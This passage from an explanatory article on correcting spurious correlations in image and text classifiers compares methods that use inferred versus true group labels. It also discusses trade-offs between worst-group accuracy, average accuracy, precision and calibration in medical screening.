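SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. On the other five, four methods that need group labels gave 20 comparisons with the uncorrected model. With true labels, the correction lowered worst-group accuracy once. With SpRAy's labels, it did so four times. Three of these cases came from one version of Camelyon17, in which the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue and 98% of the cancerous samples come from one hospital:

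| Method | Worst group, true labels | Worst group, SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| DFR | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| P-ClArC | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 54.9% | 34.7% |

P-ClArC removes the direction associated with the spurious attribute from a network's features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. SpRAy's inferred labels were wrong for about a third of the healthy samples. Group DRO still raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 75.4% to 77.0%, so a team that checked only this average would have missed the drop in worst-group accuracy.

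Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On another dataset, Group DRO scored 4.8% on the worst group with true group labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's labels. With two validation images per minority group, the choice of the best version of a model is close to random.

The most consistent method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. CFKD alters each image until the model's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data. The method needs no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Both researchers had published on CFKD before, so the study is less independent on CFKD than on the other methods. CFKD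 also lowered worst-group accuracy on the same version of Camelyon17, from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The study did not test JTT, EIIL or XRM. Its results show how much poor guesses can harm the performance of methods designed for true groups, especially when data are scarce. Pezeshki and colleagues report a similar case on a large dataset, CivilComments, where subsampling with XRM's groups scored 44.6%. Subsampling by class, with no inferred groups, scored 65.4%.

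### The cost in average accuracy

A spurious feature is useful as long as the correlation holds, so a model that stops using it can lose accuracy on the majority. On Coloured MNIST, a model that switches from colour to shape gives up ten points of average accuracy unless the correlation changes. On other data the cost varies, as Pezeshki and colleagues' results show:

| Dataset | ERM, average | XRM, average | ERM, worst group | XRM, worst group |
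|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5% | 89.3% | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 91.4% | 54.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.1% | 75.8% | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 81.3% | 84.0% | 67.2% | 72.2% |

On CelebA, XRM raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points and lowered average accuracy by four, a trade-off many teams would accept. On MultiNLI, average accuracy fell by more than worst-group accuracy rose. The rise in average accuracy on Waterbirds probably comes from the test set, where the balanced backgrounds give the minority groups much more weight in the average.

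### Precision in a medical classifier

Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall because it measures the share of a group's members that the model labels correctly. Precision measures the share of the model's predictions of a given label that are correct. Across the models in their benchmark, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, and several other measures also got worse as worst-group accuracy rose. They warn that this is alarming for medical uses such as reading chest X-rays.

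An example shows what is at stake. If a share $\pi$ of patients are ill, and a classifier detects a share $s$ of the ill patients and correctly clears a share $t$ of the healthy ones, the precision of its positive results is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A classifier with $s = 0.60$ and $t = 0.95$ flags 105 patients, of whom 60 are ill, so its precision is 57%. After retraining, it might have $s = t = 0.80$. Accuracy on the worse class rises from 60% to 80%, but the classifier now flags 260 patients, of whom 80 are ill, so precision falls to 31%. That may be a good tradeoff for a screening test with a cheap follow-up, but it would be a bad one if a positive result led directly to surgery.

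Reweighting also distorts the predicted probabilities. In this example, giving ill and healthy patients equal total weight multiplies the odds of illness by nine, so a well-fitted model would report a 10% risk as 50%. A team that knows how common the illness is can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by nine, but it will lose much of the gain in detection if it keeps the same cut-off for flagging patients.

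Yang and colleagues call the tradeoff fundamental, but a correlation between models isn't enough to establish that. Many methods in the benchmark balance the classes, which makes a classifier more likely to predict the rare class and so raises recall and lowers precision, but a model with better features could improve both recall and precision.
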